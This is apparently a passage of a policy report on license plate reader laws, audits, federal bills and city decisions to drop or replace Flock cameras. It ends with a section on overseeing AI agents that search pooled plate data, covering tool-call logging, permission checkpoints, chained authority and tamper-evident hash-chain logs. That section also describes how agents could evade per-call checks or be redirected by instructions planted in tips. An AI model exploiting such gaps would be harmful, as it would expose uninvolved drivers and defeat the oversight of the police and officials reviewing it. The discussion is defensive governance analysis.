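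All three of the newer laws also require a check before police stop a car because of an alert. In Kentucky, an officer or dispatcher must compare the photograph with the alert. Washington officers without other grounds for the stop must check that the plate on the car matches the picture, then confirm separately that the number is on an approved list. Those checks would probably have prevented the Toledo stop, which began with a misread plate. They wouldn't have helped Michael Smith in Jackson Township, whose listing was out of date, because none of these laws requires officers to call the agency that listed the plate.

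### Audits and penalties

As of August 2026, 13 states required audits and eight had made misuse of plate readers a separate crime. The lack of a separate crime in Idaho helped a sheriff avoid charges after more than 700 searches for his wife's vehicle.

Washington State requires agencies to review "all access to and use of" their systems each year. At one minute per search, the Spokane County sheriff's office would need one or two full-time employees to review its own staff's searches, not counting searches by other agencies.

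An agency in Washington must also keep its search logs for two years, and they must include who searched, what they searched for and the case number. In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names and plate numbers from the logs of searches by outside agencies. If the law means a city must hold these details for every search of its cameras, the reduced logs wouldn't satisfy it. Flock could fix this by giving Washington agencies fuller logs.

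Virginia and Washington both exclude some illegally obtained plate reader evidence from trials. Virginia's rule covers improper sharing as well as improper searches, while Washington's covers only knowing violations of its law's section on permitted uses. Neither rule can prevent a Texas prosecutor from using a plate read from Virginia in a Texas court.

Virginia's criminal penalty hardly applies to unintentional violations, the most common problem, because the crime requires an officer to act "willfully and intentionally". A police department that forgot to turn off national sharing could expose millions of license plate reads without anyone committing a crime.

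### Whether police followed the rules

In October 2023, when California's law was almost eight years old, state attorney general Rob Bonta issued guidance telling police that they could not share reads with federal or out-of-state agencies. Earlier that year, EFF and the ACLU had written to 71 California police agencies that they said were sharing reads in this way. Most of the public evidence came from records requested by outside groups, not from the agencies' own audits.

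El Cajon, a city near San Diego, kept sharing its reads. Bonta sued the city in October 2025, alleging that it had given police in more than two dozen states access to them. The city disputed his interpretation of the law, so the sharing was deliberate and not the result of an overlooked setting. A city that disagrees with the state can keep sharing until a court stops it, unless the software blocks the sharing.

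Drivers have also brought class actions under California's law. With minimum damages of $2,500 each, a class of 100,000 drivers could claim $250 million, which would worry a company or city far more than most fines. But the law lets people sue only if a violation harmed them. Few drivers know whether anyone outside the state looked up their car, and a court may not accept that sharing alone harmed them.

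Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began investigating after it emerged that the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion included Illinois cameras. In June 2025, Flock cut off 47 out-of-state agencies and introduced its filter for searches that state law prohibits. That August, Giannoulias announced that a state audit of 12 local police agencies had found that Customs and Border Protection could access Illinois license plate data. The audit led Flock to pause its federal pilot programs nationwide.

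The Illinois case also shows why written promises work poorly in a national pool. A department can collect a promise from each agency it approves by name, but it would need thousands of promises if it opened its plate reads to the whole country.

Virginia has the best figures on compliance. In the Virginia State Crime Commission's first survey, 33 agencies reported keeping reads for more than 21 days and 26 had no policy. A year later, seven reported keeping reads that long and six had no policy, according to Cline (2026), in *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns*. The actual improvement is probably larger, because the response rate was 70 percent in the first survey and nearly all agencies with readers answered the second.

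These are the agencies' own answers, though, and the commission's staff couldn't tell whether agencies were following every part of the law. Search logs are better evidence. WHRO (2026) analyzed 200,000 log entries from nearly 150 Virginia agencies, covering July to October 2025, the first months of the new law. Officers often gave vague reasons for their searches, although the law requires a specific purpose. The analysis also supported the commission's finding that Virginia agencies had apparently shared data with 800 agencies in other states after the ban took effect.

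Duane Barron, a board member of the advocacy group Justice Forward, told the Virginia Crime Commission that dozens of agencies were breaking the law and only two people had been charged. In November 2026 the commission recommended tougher penalties, under which officers who broke the sharing rules would lose their certification and agencies would pay $5,000 for each record shared, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026).

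The size of that fine would depend on what counts as a shared record. If only retrieved reads counted, an officer in another state who retrieved 50 would trigger a fine of $250,000. If every read that outsiders could search counted, a single camera making 6,000 reads a day would accumulate 126,000 in 21 days, and the fine would be $630 million. No court would enforce that against a small town, so the legislature would need to define "shared record".

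The commission also wants to let Virginia police share reads with federal and out-of-state agencies without a court order when someone faces an imminent threat of bodily harm. This exception is sensible for a kidnapping, but it would also have fit the Texas sheriff's explanation that his office searched for the woman who had had an abortion because she might bleed to death. Requiring a judge to review each emergency request within a few days would make the exception harder to abuse without delaying a rescue.

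### Rules the software can enforce

Virginia lets police buy only state-approved systems, and the company must certify that its system can delete reads after 21 days, but someone still has to choose that setting. Flock Safety's *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington?* (2026) says the company applied the 21-day limit to all its agency customers in Washington. Flock announced this within days of the governor signing the law. In Virginia, by contrast, the state's first survey found 33 agencies still over the limit, though some of them may have used suppliers other than Flock.

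Flock also reduced the sharing options available to Washington agencies and says its filters remove the state's cameras from searches connected to immigration or reproductive health care. The filters are less reliable than the deletion rule because a computer can check how old a plate read is and which state an officer works in, but not whether the reason an officer enters for a search is true.

Strict software can also block useful police work. Washington's law names the databases that police may use for alerts, including the FBI's lists of kidnapped and missing people but not its list of stolen cars. Flock responded by removing access to all alerts from the FBI's national database while it developed state alternatives. Police can still get alerts about stolen cars through state and local lists, but a car stolen in Oregon might not be on those lists.

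Other parts of Washington's law depend on individual police departments, which must register their systems with the attorney general, move cameras away from protected places, train officers and carry out the yearly audit. Departments don't have to publish their first annual reports until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet on how many comply.

Those reports must include camera locations, which will let residents check for themselves whether some of the rules are being followed. Kentucky legislators considered requiring police to keep a public list of fixed cameras, but left that amendment out of the final law. Washington's logs also remain open to public records requests, with plates partly redacted, while Virginia's are exempt. Both states now exempt the reads themselves. Washington's exemption reverses the effect of the Skagit County ruling, made less than five months earlier.

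### The Ban Flock Act

Congress could set one rule for all the pooled data. On October 2, 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley announced the Ban Flock Act, which would cover plate readers from every company. Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026) says the bill would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers and "block federal funding from state and local governments that use this technology". Rowe's *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras* (2026) says federal agencies also couldn't access data from other agencies' readers. People whose rights were violated could sue the federal government.

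Despite its name, the bill wouldn't directly ban Flock or stop a city from running cameras with its own money. How many cities kept their cameras would depend on which federal funds they stood to lose. Raleigh pays Flock about $75,000 a year, so losing all federal funding would cost it far more than the cameras could be worth. Losing only a small policing grant might not lead the city to give them up. A very broad cutoff could also run into constitutional limits on how far Congress may use funding to pressure states.

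The bill's ban on federal access would make it illegal for the Border Patrol to search local reads itself. It might also stop a local officer from running a search for a federal agent and passing on the result, depending on how the bill defines access. The bill's sponsors do not describe any limits on how long a city that kept its cameras could store reads or which other cities could search them.

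Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a milder bill two days earlier. His Stop Flock Abuse Act would let local police keep using the readers but limit retention to 10 days, require written approval before each search, and ban facial recognition on the cameras, according to Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*. The 10-day limit is shorter than those in Virginia, Washington and Kentucky law, but longer than Flock's seven-day default for new customers. Chad Marlow of the ACLU welcomed the bipartisan interest but said only a ban would fully protect people.

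At least nine federal proposals were pending or expected by November 10, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). One, from Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, would generally require federal agencies to get a warrant to access a plate reader network, with exceptions for emergencies, missing people and some security agencies. Another, from Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee, would bar federal agencies from running such systems and stop states and cities from spending federal money on them. Burchett's proposal might be easier on cities than the Ban Flock Act, because a city could keep its cameras and its federal grants if it paid for the cameras itself.

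The Ban Flock Act is still a proposal. In early October, Smalley reported that observers thought legislation to restrict plate readers had a real chance of passing, but that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for votes in the session after the November elections. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

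## City votes to drop, replace or restrict the cameras

Most city councils control the money for the cameras, so they can act without waiting for Congress or the courts. When a contract is about to expire, a council can end the program, hire another company, renew with new conditions or renew without them. From August to November 2026, four city councils between them made all four choices.

### Ending the program

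Columbia, Missouri, approved its Flock cameras in October 2024 over the objections of some council members. One of them, Valerie Carroll, noted that Columbia has a sanctuary ordinance and other communities don't. The Maneater, the University of Missouri's student newspaper, quotes her as saying she was "not comfortable creating material that can be used against our citizens". Her worry was reasonable because a city can restrict its own police but not the outside agencies that search its plate reads.

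In September 2026, six months before Columbia's contract with Flock Safety was due to end, council member Christina Hartman proposed a public hearing on the cameras (Alarcon, *Columbia City Council to hold public hearing on Flock cameras*, 2026). The council debated the wording of the motion for about half an hour (KBIA, *Columbia City Council plans public hearing on Flock cameras*, 2026). Dozens of residents came to the hearing on November 9 to urge the council to drop Flock, and the council voted 5 to 2 not to renew the contract (Matos, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). The police chief expects dozens of cameras to shut down in March (Crow's Nest, *Columbia rejects Flock camera renewal*, 2026).

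The vote may not end plate reading in Columbia. The following week the council passed a motion to look for alternatives to Flock (KBIA's *City Council approves motion to identify alternatives to Flock cameras* (2026)), which could include another company's readers. By contrast, the sheriff's office in Pulaski County, Missouri, said it would not renew with Flock or replace the cameras with Axon's, according to KBIA's *Pulaski County Sheriff's Office to stop using Flock cameras* (2026). After weeks of study and public comment, the council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8 to 0 to discontinue the readers (Green (2026), in *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*).

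Some cities dropped cameras that their officials thought worked. Tempe, Arizona, found no misuse of its own system, and its mayor said the cameras had helped police, "but the risk of misuse is too great" (The Signal, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*, 2026). The mayor of Columbus, Ohio, also said the technology had helped police when he announced on December 2 that the city would not renew its contract (J News Network, *Columbus will not renew its Flock license plate reader contract, mayor says*, 2026). The council president cited broken public trust and unresolved privacy concerns (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). Better evidence that the cameras reduce car theft probably wouldn't have changed either decision.

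### Changing supplier

On October 21, 2026, Reno's council voted 5 to 2 to approve an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes license plate readers to replace the city's Flock cameras (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). The agreement averages about $2.7 million a year, but that covers more than the plate readers.

Other cities have also considered or approved replacement readers as part of a package. In August, Hayward, California, considered a five-year Axon agreement, worth up to $2,945,000, that would cover 64 replacement readers, emergency-response drones and other technology for a real-time information center (City of Hayward, 2026). Glenwood Springs, Colorado, approved drones and replacement readers together, according to the Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract*.

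A package may be cheaper and easier for police to use, but it also makes the readers harder to drop, because a council that turned against them would have to renegotiate an agreement that also covers equipment it wants to keep. The first detailed description of Flock's AI agent came 18 months after the company launched free-text search, and Reno's contract runs more than five times that long. Unless the contract lets the council approve new search tools, police could gain abilities that nobody discussed at the October vote.

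Denver's council voted 7 to 6 to replace its Flock cameras under a one-year, $150,000 contract with Axon. The contract covers 50 cameras, fewer than half as many as Flock had installed (Denver7's *Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*). Because the contract lasts only a year, the council can then reconsider with evidence of how the system has worked.

### Renewing with and without conditions

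The Oklahoma City Council voted 5 to 3 on August 18, 2026, to renew its contract with Flock. It was the third renewal since 2023 and the first in which the council imposed detailed rules, according to *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026). No resident spoke in favor of Flock. Only one of the five members who voted yes openly supported the contract, while all three who voted no explained their reservations.

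Smothers describes the amendment as sweeping regulation of city police's access to Flock data. Such rules could deter a local officer from looking up a former partner, provided somebody checks the searches. To restrict officers in other states who search Oklahoma City's reads through the pool, the city would also need to limit sharing. Police in Apex, North Carolina, kept their cameras but now share reads only within the state and with its four neighbors, according to Crow's Nest. That excludes most of the country, though many agencies still have access.

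Carrollton, Texas, near Dallas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras in September 2026 despite residents' concerns about surveillance, transparency and cost (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*). Police can support renewal by naming cases in which a camera helped find a suspect, but most drivers never learn that somebody has looked them up. A council that hears only about known cases will therefore tend to hear more about benefits than harms.

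### How many places have left

Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, has counted 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, TechSpot reports. Ninety of them did so in August 2026, about four times as many as in July. The count ends before the decisions in Reno, Columbia and Columbus, so the total is now higher.

Other groups have lower totals. Ban Flock Cameras, a public information project, counted 82 terminated contracts in 28 states from August 2021 to May 2026, according to Common Dreams. That fits Secure Justice's figure fairly well, since adding about 22 for July and 90 for August brings the total to about 194, which leaves about 20 for June. The mapping project DeFlock had found at least 100 cities by late August, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). DeFlock's count is lower even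 though it includes deactivated cameras and contracts with similar companies, so its list is probably less complete.

Some places have left Flock without a council vote. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists places that have left, with the date, the reason and whether they ended the contract early or let it expire. In Arvada, Colorado, the police chief announced the departure. Maries County, Missouri, ended its contract after Flock officials missed a meeting with the county.

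Flock says it is still growing. In August it said it had added seven times as many customers in 2026 as it had lost, and it later said new partnerships with cities outpaced non-renewals by ten to one. Both sides could be right, because 214 is about 3.5 percent of the more than 6,000 communities where Flock operates. But the ten-to-one ratio is unlikely to hold for August, when 90 places left, because Flock would have needed 900 new ones. The ratio could also be inflated if "non-renewals" leaves out contracts that cities ended early, such as the one in Maries County.

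Neither count measures how many drivers the changes affect. Losing Columbus counts the same as losing a small town, and a new contract with a village of 500 people offsets either loss. The 214 also counts departures from Flock, so a city that switches to Axon counts the same as one that takes its cameras down. Some cities may return to Flock. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire in the summer of 2026 but were drafting a new one with stronger protections. Flock's job cuts in October and December suggest that the company is under pressure, though they don't show how much of that pressure comes from cancellations.

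### When cameras outlast the contract

In June 2026 a committee of Cleveland's council voted against extending the city's $250,000 Flock contract, although police officials warned that losing the system would be "crippling" to investigations. Without the council's approval, the contract would expire on June 29 (Axios, 2026, *Council committee declines to renew Flock contract*). The cameras stayed on after that date, and police kept using them. A police sergeant said they would keep running until at least July 15, when the council was due to take up the contract again. The council approved the renewal in mid-July (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal*).

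Police had a practical reason to keep the cameras on, since the proposal still had to go to another committee and the council might approve it. But the system collected plate reads for about two weeks after its contract expired, and it is unclear what terms governed them. Keeping the cameras on also weakened the council's main power, because a council can't turn cameras off simply by declining to renew a contract if they keep running after it lapses.

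In 2025, after Denver's council voted to end the city's relationship with Flock, the mayor negotiated a six-month extension. The extension didn't need the council's approval because it was free. Phoenix's access to the national database avoided a council vote for the same reason.

Flock has also reinstalled cameras after cities ended their contracts. In September 2026, it put its readers back in Grass Valley, California, less than a month after police had ended the contract and removed them all. It also put two cameras back in Dayton, Minnesota, which had canceled its contract in August and had told the company that the program was on hold and no work should go ahead. Installation crews may have done this by mistake, using old work orders, but a company that operates in thousands of towns needs a reliable way to tell its crews which ones have ended their contracts.

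Verona, Wisconsin, had trouble getting its cameras removed after its council voted in November 2025 not to renew. The city asked Flock several times to take them down. Flock objected when the city proposed to do it itself, so the city covered the cameras with trash bags until the company removed them on February 4, 2026. Flock had some justification, because it owns the equipment and the contracts ran until April and July. It also said the cameras weren't operating, but residents couldn't confirm that by looking at them. With the bags on, residents could see that the lenses were covered.

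Mountain View, California, avoided this uncertainty by turning its cameras off on February 2, 2026, before the council voted unanimously on February 24 to terminate the contract (City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026)). Other cities could require in their contracts that the company stop collecting reads on the day the contract expires, remove the cameras by a fixed date and pay a penalty for each day it is late.

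### Cameras bought without a vote

A council can also miss its chance to decide before the cameras are bought. Knox County, Tennessee, bought Flock cameras in batches of $24,990, $10 below the amount that typically requires extra review by the mayor's office. At $3,000 per camera per year, the price in Denver's Axon contract, $24,990 would cover eight cameras for a year. Ten such purchases would cover 80 cameras for almost $250,000, with each purchase still below the threshold.

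The county later asked Flock to remove the cameras, and the contract was declared invalid. Flock responded that government agencies should follow their own purchasing rules. The county was responsible for its purchases, but a supplier that receives several orders just under a round number also has reason to question them.

The city council in Coralville, Iowa, voted without much information when it approved a two-year, $36,000 Flock contract as part of the city budget in April 2025. A slide in the finance director's presentation mentioned "license plate reading system access" but didn't explain it. According to Iowa Public Radio (2026), residents later demanded to know how the city could have signed such a contract without the council's knowledge. In Maryville, Tennessee, police started using Flock cameras in 2020, four years before the city council voted on them.

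Spending thresholds spare councils from debating every small purchase. They work badly for surveillance, because a cheap contract can give thousands of outside agencies access to data on residents' movements. A council could instead require a separate vote on any system that collects or searches location data, whatever it costs. That rule would cover the batches in Knox County, the budget line in Coralville and free access like Phoenix's.

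### Whether another supplier is safer

Stanley (2026) of the ACLU writes in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* that Flock deserves the criticism but that switching to another provider "won't necessarily improve anything". Flock says in its defense that cities control their sharing settings (Michigan Public, 2026). If so, a city that shared data too widely with Flock could do the same with Axon.

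Denver's officials disagree. They say Axon's system fits the city's privacy and security standards better and that federal agents won't have access to it (CBS News' *Denver city leaders say new Axon surveillance system adds privacy safeguards*). CBS News reports that under the terms they announced, Axon may not keep data for more than 21 days unless it is part of an active investigation, Denver owns all the data, and the city will review the company regularly. But Denver's council questioned whether Axon could manage the system responsibly (Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026)).

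Denver's new Axon system should hold much less data than its Flock system. It has 50 cameras and keeps reads for 21 days, while the Flock system had more than 100 cameras. If the Flock system kept reads for the company's standard 30 days and each camera sees similar traffic, the new system will hold at most about 35 percent as much data. But the reduction comes from fewer cameras and shorter retention, and Denver could have asked Flock for both. Colorado's ban on using the data for civil immigration enforcement is state law, so it applies whichever vendor Denver uses.

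Leaving Flock takes a city's new reads out of Flock's national pool, which improves privacy. How long that gain lasts depends on what the new supplier's customers share with one another. If hundreds of cities moved to Axon and opened their reads to other departments, they would recreate the pool on Axon's system.

Switching from Flock to Axon could also make misuse harder for outsiders to find, because much less is public about searches of Axon's readers. A city that changes supplier should therefore require logs at least as detailed as the ones Flock used to provide, and publish them with the plate numbers removed. Otherwise, reports of abuse might fall just because fewer people could look for it.

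### Driving through the next town

A vote protects drivers only from the cameras it removes. Jefferson City, Missouri, a short drive from Columbia, has 21 Flock readers. *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use* (Kaminski, 2026) reports that the council renewed them in August 2026 with one vote against. Suppose a Columbia resident works in Jefferson City and passes two cameras in each city in each direction. The cameras now record the resident's plate eight times a day. After Columbia's cameras shut down, Jefferson City's will still record it four times a day, enough to show which days the resident works and when they arrive and leave.

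Police would lose the plate reads from the Columbia end of the commute and most records of evening and weekend trips around town. A resident who rarely leaves Columbia would gain much more privacy than the commuter. Private cameras would still record both, because a council's decision about police cameras doesn't cancel a store's or neighborhood association's contract with Flock.

Leaving also doesn't necessarily stop a city's police from searching other cities' reads, as Phoenix's free access showed. If Columbia's police kept that kind of access, they could still look up residents who drove through Jefferson City. A council that wants to leave the pool entirely has to both switch off its own cameras and end its police department's access to other cities' reads.

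Neighboring cities could protect commuters better by acting together, but each council answers to its own voters, and the councils in Columbia and Jefferson City wanted different things. A state can set one rule for both cities. Texas and Florida had each significantly restricted the use of Flock by early September 2026, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. A statewide limit on retaining or sharing plate data would cover a commuter's whole trip, including the part through a city whose council wanted to keep its cameras.

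## Lessons for AI agents with access to pooled data

Legislatures, cities and suppliers designed most controls on plate reader searches for human officers. According to The Next Web, the safeguards Flock announced in August 2026, such as case codes and automatic lockouts, are designed for a system in which a person starts each search. An AI agent such as OS Investigate can turn one request into dozens of searches and choose whom to look up as it goes. Some controls would work as well on an agent as on an officer, but others depend on human limits, such as how many plates a person has time to check.

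### One request, 66 tool calls

A detective investigating a shooting asks an agent for likely witnesses. The agent looks for cars that passed through the neighborhood between 5 and 7 p.m. during the past two weeks. It queries 40 cameras, finds 3,000 different plates, ranks them by how often each appears, and looks up the owners of the top 25. The numbers are invented, but the request resembles one of OS Investigate's ready-made prompts. The agent makes 66 tool calls: one for each camera, one for the ranking, and one for each owner.

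| Step | Tool calls | What a record of every call would show |
|---|---|---|
| Search the reads | 40 | Which cameras, which cities they belong to, and the dates and hours searched |
| Rank the plates | 1 | The ranking rule, all 3,000 plates, and the cutoff |
| Look up the owners | 25 | Each plate, the database used, and the names and addresses returned |

If the system logs only the detective's request, the entry will contain one user, one case number and one reason, perhaps "homicide". That entry could look much like one for a single-car search. The code that WIRED examined doesn't show what Flock's servers record, so it is unclear whether OS Investigate would log one search or 66.

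A flag for repeated searches would miss this request because the detective didn't type a plate and the agent looked up each of the 25 plates only once.

A reviewer with a record of every call could check whether each of the 25 cars had passed a camera on the evening of the shooting. If nine had not, the agent gave police nine people's names and addresses without evidence that they were there. The reviewer could also ask why the agent gave 25 names rather than 10.

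An officer could also use a witness search to hide stalking. To monitor when a former partner comes home, he could draw the search area around her street and cite a real burglary nearby. Her car would probably rank near the top because she lives there. If he made ten such requests under ten case numbers, they would look like ten investigations in a log of requests, but a log of the agent's tool calls would show her plate in all ten sets of lookups.

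The Spokane County sheriff's staff ran about 550 searches a day. If each became a request with 66 calls, the fuller log would grow by 36,300 entries a day, which would take 605 hours to read at one entry a minute. Reviewers would need software that groups the calls by request and compares them across cases. The log would also contain the names of people nobody suspects, so a redaction mistake could expose more than the leaks of plate searches did. Replacing names and plates with consistent codes would reduce that risk.

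### Which controls depend on a human searcher

A retention limit stops both officers and agents from searching reads that the system has deleted, but it may not cover copies they saved earlier. An officer might save one or two maps, while an agent could save the results of the same search every night. If the database kept reads for seven days, the agent would still have a month of them after 30 nights.

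An agent's conclusions can also outlast the data behind them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states of information in AI systems, including collected, inferred, remembered and acted upon, and argues that traditional data governance covers only collected information. Similarly, a deadline for deleting plate reads covers only the reads. If an agent infers from a week of reads that somebody works nights at a hospital, that conclusion could stay in a case file for years. A retention rule for agents should therefore also cover what they infer and save.

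Sharing settings are also enforceable against an agent, since the server can refuse a search of any network that hasn't granted access. But officers' limited time has protected drivers too. Police in Fort Collins often start with the city's own cameras and widen a search only if they have time. An agent has time to search every network open to it. This makes a large difference for identity lookups, which take a person minutes each, though only a small one where officers already search thousands of networks at once. A city might reasonably let another department's officers search its plate reads but refuse access to that department's agents, so officer and agent access should be separate settings.

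A stated reason works less well when an agent searches, because one reason has to justify everything the agent does. "Homicide" is a good reason to look up cars near a shooting, but a weak one to look up the relatives of the driver ranked twenty-fifth. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, explains that purpose limits and access controls were designed for stored data and single releases. An agent runs many queries and combines the results, so its tenth query may serve a purpose that nobody considered at the start.

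Reviewers would also learn less from the quality of the entries. They can spot careless officers by reasons such as "xxxx", but an agent that fills in the field can supply a well-written reason and a correct case number for a bad search as easily as for a good one.

Audit Assistance, Flock's tool for detecting misuse, looks for activity outside an agency's typical usage, according to Police Magazine. If detectives start using agents, one who makes five witness requests a day would generate 330 tool calls. Once that is normal, a few hundred calls by one officer won't stand out. Bursts of searches at night are a warning sign when officers run the searches themselves, but Flock designed its agent to work while the detective sleeps. Better measures would be how many different people an officer's requests expose and how often the same person appears in unrelated cases.

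Human review works only if reviewers can keep up. If ten detectives each made five witness requests a day, their agents would look up 1,250 owners. A supervisor who spent a minute on each owner would need almost 21 hours. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, warns that people who get too many approval requests with too little context will start to rubber-stamp them. A supervisor could more realistically review the 50 requests before any names appear, which would take about four hours at five minutes each.

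### Permission for each tool and purpose

Several recent designs put a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. *ActGov* (2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The software gives the agent only the tools its task requires, and a call to one of them runs only if it also passes a set of security rules. A language model labels facts for these checks, such as whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted email, but it doesn't decide whether the call runs. These checks would matter for an AI agent used by police to read tips or web pages, because a stranger could write instructions into them.

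In *Agentao* (2026), the checkpoint can allow a call, deny it, or ask a person to confirm it. For a witness search, a department might set these rules:

- **Allow:** searching chosen cameras around the time of the shooting.
- **Ask a supervisor:** looking up the owner of a plate.
- **Deny:** looking up relatives, phone numbers or arrest records.

The rules for a missing child could be looser, since relatives may be the people police most need to reach.

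*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) would make such permissions temporary. Each request produces a short-lived certificate that restricts which of its available tools the agent can use, so permission to look up vehicle owners for a shooting investigation wouldn't carry over to the next request. The certificate doesn't prove that anyone later uses the data properly. An officer could obtain 25 addresses for a real case and visit one of them for private reasons.

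Checking each call separately can also miss the harm that several calls do together. Tallam's example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and to send outside messages, so it can leak a file in two permitted steps. In a witness search, the camera queries return plates without names, and each owner lookup reveals one name. Together, the queries and lookups produce a list of people who regularly spend time in a neighborhood.

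Tallam's design records what the agent has already done in a session. A department could then allow an owner lookup for a plate the detective typed, but require approval for a plate the agent found by searching an area. This rule requires software that records where each plate came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes a system called Agent-Sentry that tracks the source of each value in a tool call. *AgentGuard* (2026) also checks for risks that involve several tools, using fixed rules, AI-assisted checks and manual review.

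An agent in a pooled network also needs limits from the agencies that own the data. Tallam treats its authority as a chain, in which each link can pass on only permissions it already has:

**K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ**

Each *K* is the set of permissions at one link, and *K\** contains only those found at every link. Suppose a city lets an outside department search its reads for stolen cars and violent crimes, and that department lets its auto theft unit search only for stolen cars. An agent working for the unit couldn't use the city's reads to find witnesses to a shooting, even if a detective asked it to. Tallam tested the calculation on 5,000 randomly generated chains. The software worked out the right permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the giver didn't have. The method wouldn't stop a detective from running a search for a federal colleague, because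 the colleague never appears in the chain.

These designs are for AI agents in general, so a police department or its supplier would still have to define the purposes and decide which tools each purpose needs. The software also couldn't confirm that a detective's stated purpose was true.

### Approval before names, and a cap on how many

If the rule covered only registration lookups, an agent could find the same name through another tool. WIRED reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police*, that OS Investigate's tools can access commercial databases containing Social Security numbers and email addresses. Tallam would base approval on what a call achieves, not which tool it uses, so any call that identified a person from a plate would need approval. The paper's example is a customer service agent that needs approval for a large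 refund but could get around the rule by issuing several small credits.

A cap on the number of people identified per request would have the same loophole, because a detective could split one large request into several small ones, so the system should also count people across the whole case. It should count relatives too, because if each of the 25 lookups also returned three relatives, one request would expose 100 people.

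A low cap doesn't have to make the search less useful. Suppose three of the 3,000 drivers saw the shooting. Looking up 25 drivers at random would find at least one of them about 2.5 percent of the time. Ranking cars by how often they appear should do somewhat better, because regulars are more likely to have been there. But the agent could start with the cars that passed within ten minutes of the shooting. If 60 cars did, including those of the three witnesses, looking up just five drivers at random would find a witness about 23 percent of the time. The narrower search would expose a fifth as many people and have about nine times the chance of success. These numbers are invented too, so a department should try different caps on past cases before choosing one.

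A supervisor could approve the search while the plates are still hidden. The approval screen would show the crime, the cameras, the hours and the number of cars, so the supervisor could notice if a detective had searched two weeks of data when ten minutes would do. In an emergency, the agent could proceed without approval and a supervisor could review the lookups afterward. Tallam leaves open how to present such requests so that people consider them properly.

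### Privacy rules that software can check

*PACT* (Park, Sayom and colleagues, 2026) turns a city's privacy policy, usually a document that software can't apply, into records that software can check. Each record contains one statement from the policy, its source, how well the evidence supports it, which data and people it covers, and what type of statement it is. For example, a promise that nobody can be identified is a commitment about outcomes, while a statement that software blurs faces only describes a procedure. After testing a system, PACT classifies each finding as consistent with a commitment, contradictory to one, covered by no commitment, or unresolved.

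PACT could show a council what its plate reader policy doesn't cover. Suppose the policy requires deletion after seven days and allows the data to be used only for criminal investigations. If a test showed that an agent could infer where most drivers work, the finding wouldn't contradict either rule. PACT would report that no commitment applied, and the council could decide whether to add one.

Park and colleagues tested the software on eight altered versions of a wearable-sensor research dataset, each containing something the dataset's rules excluded. The checks caught all eight, and none of the nine checks wrongly failed the clean version. This was a fairly easy test because the team had built the checks to enforce the explicit rules that the planted content broke.

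Another of their tests is closer to the problem of "anonymized" plate reads. It used two releases of hospital records, available only to approved users, with different patient ID numbers in each. Among records whose details appeared in both releases, a matching program ranked the right counterpart first more than 97 percent of the time. The new ID numbers worked as the hospital data's documentation described, but they didn't prevent the matching.

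PACT does not enforce rules or decide whether anyone broke the law, and the team did not test it on plate reads or police agents. Turning a policy into records also takes judgment. When an AI model repeated part of the analysis from manually reviewed records, it reproduced only 30 of 36 earlier decisions. Another of the team's checks ran on the user's computer, where modified software could bypass it, so a police agent's limits should run on the server.

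### Records that nobody can quietly change

Tallam proposes recording every decision about a tool call. Each record would include the whole chain of authority, the decision, the rules behind it, whether the system carried it out, and links to related records. The witness search would produce 66 linked records. Refused calls would also have records, so a reviewer could see an officer trying one reason after another until the system accepted one.

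To reveal tampering, the system links the records in a *hash chain*. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

**hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)**

Here *rᵢ* is the current record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and *H* is the function that calculates the new hash. If somebody changes or removes a record in the middle, the later hashes no longer match.

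Tallam ran 2,000 trials that each deleted one record at random. The chain alone revealed 88.2 percent of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, because no later record depends on the last one. A miss rate of 11.8 percent suggests that the test logs were short, perhaps eight or nine records each. In a long log, a random deletion would almost never hit the last record. But an officer hiding a search wouldn't choose at random and could delete the entry right after making it, while it is still the last record.

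Adding a separate confirmation of the latest hash revealed all 2,000 deletions. In a real network, the system would have to send that hash elsewhere often, perhaps every minute. Stanley and Yu point out that storing the hash with the vendor doesn't prevent abuse, since the vendor could replace both the record and the hash. Cities that share reads could store one another's latest hashes without revealing plates or names.

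Even an intact chain wouldn't prove that the log was complete. If a company's employees could reach the data by another route, their searches might never enter the chain.

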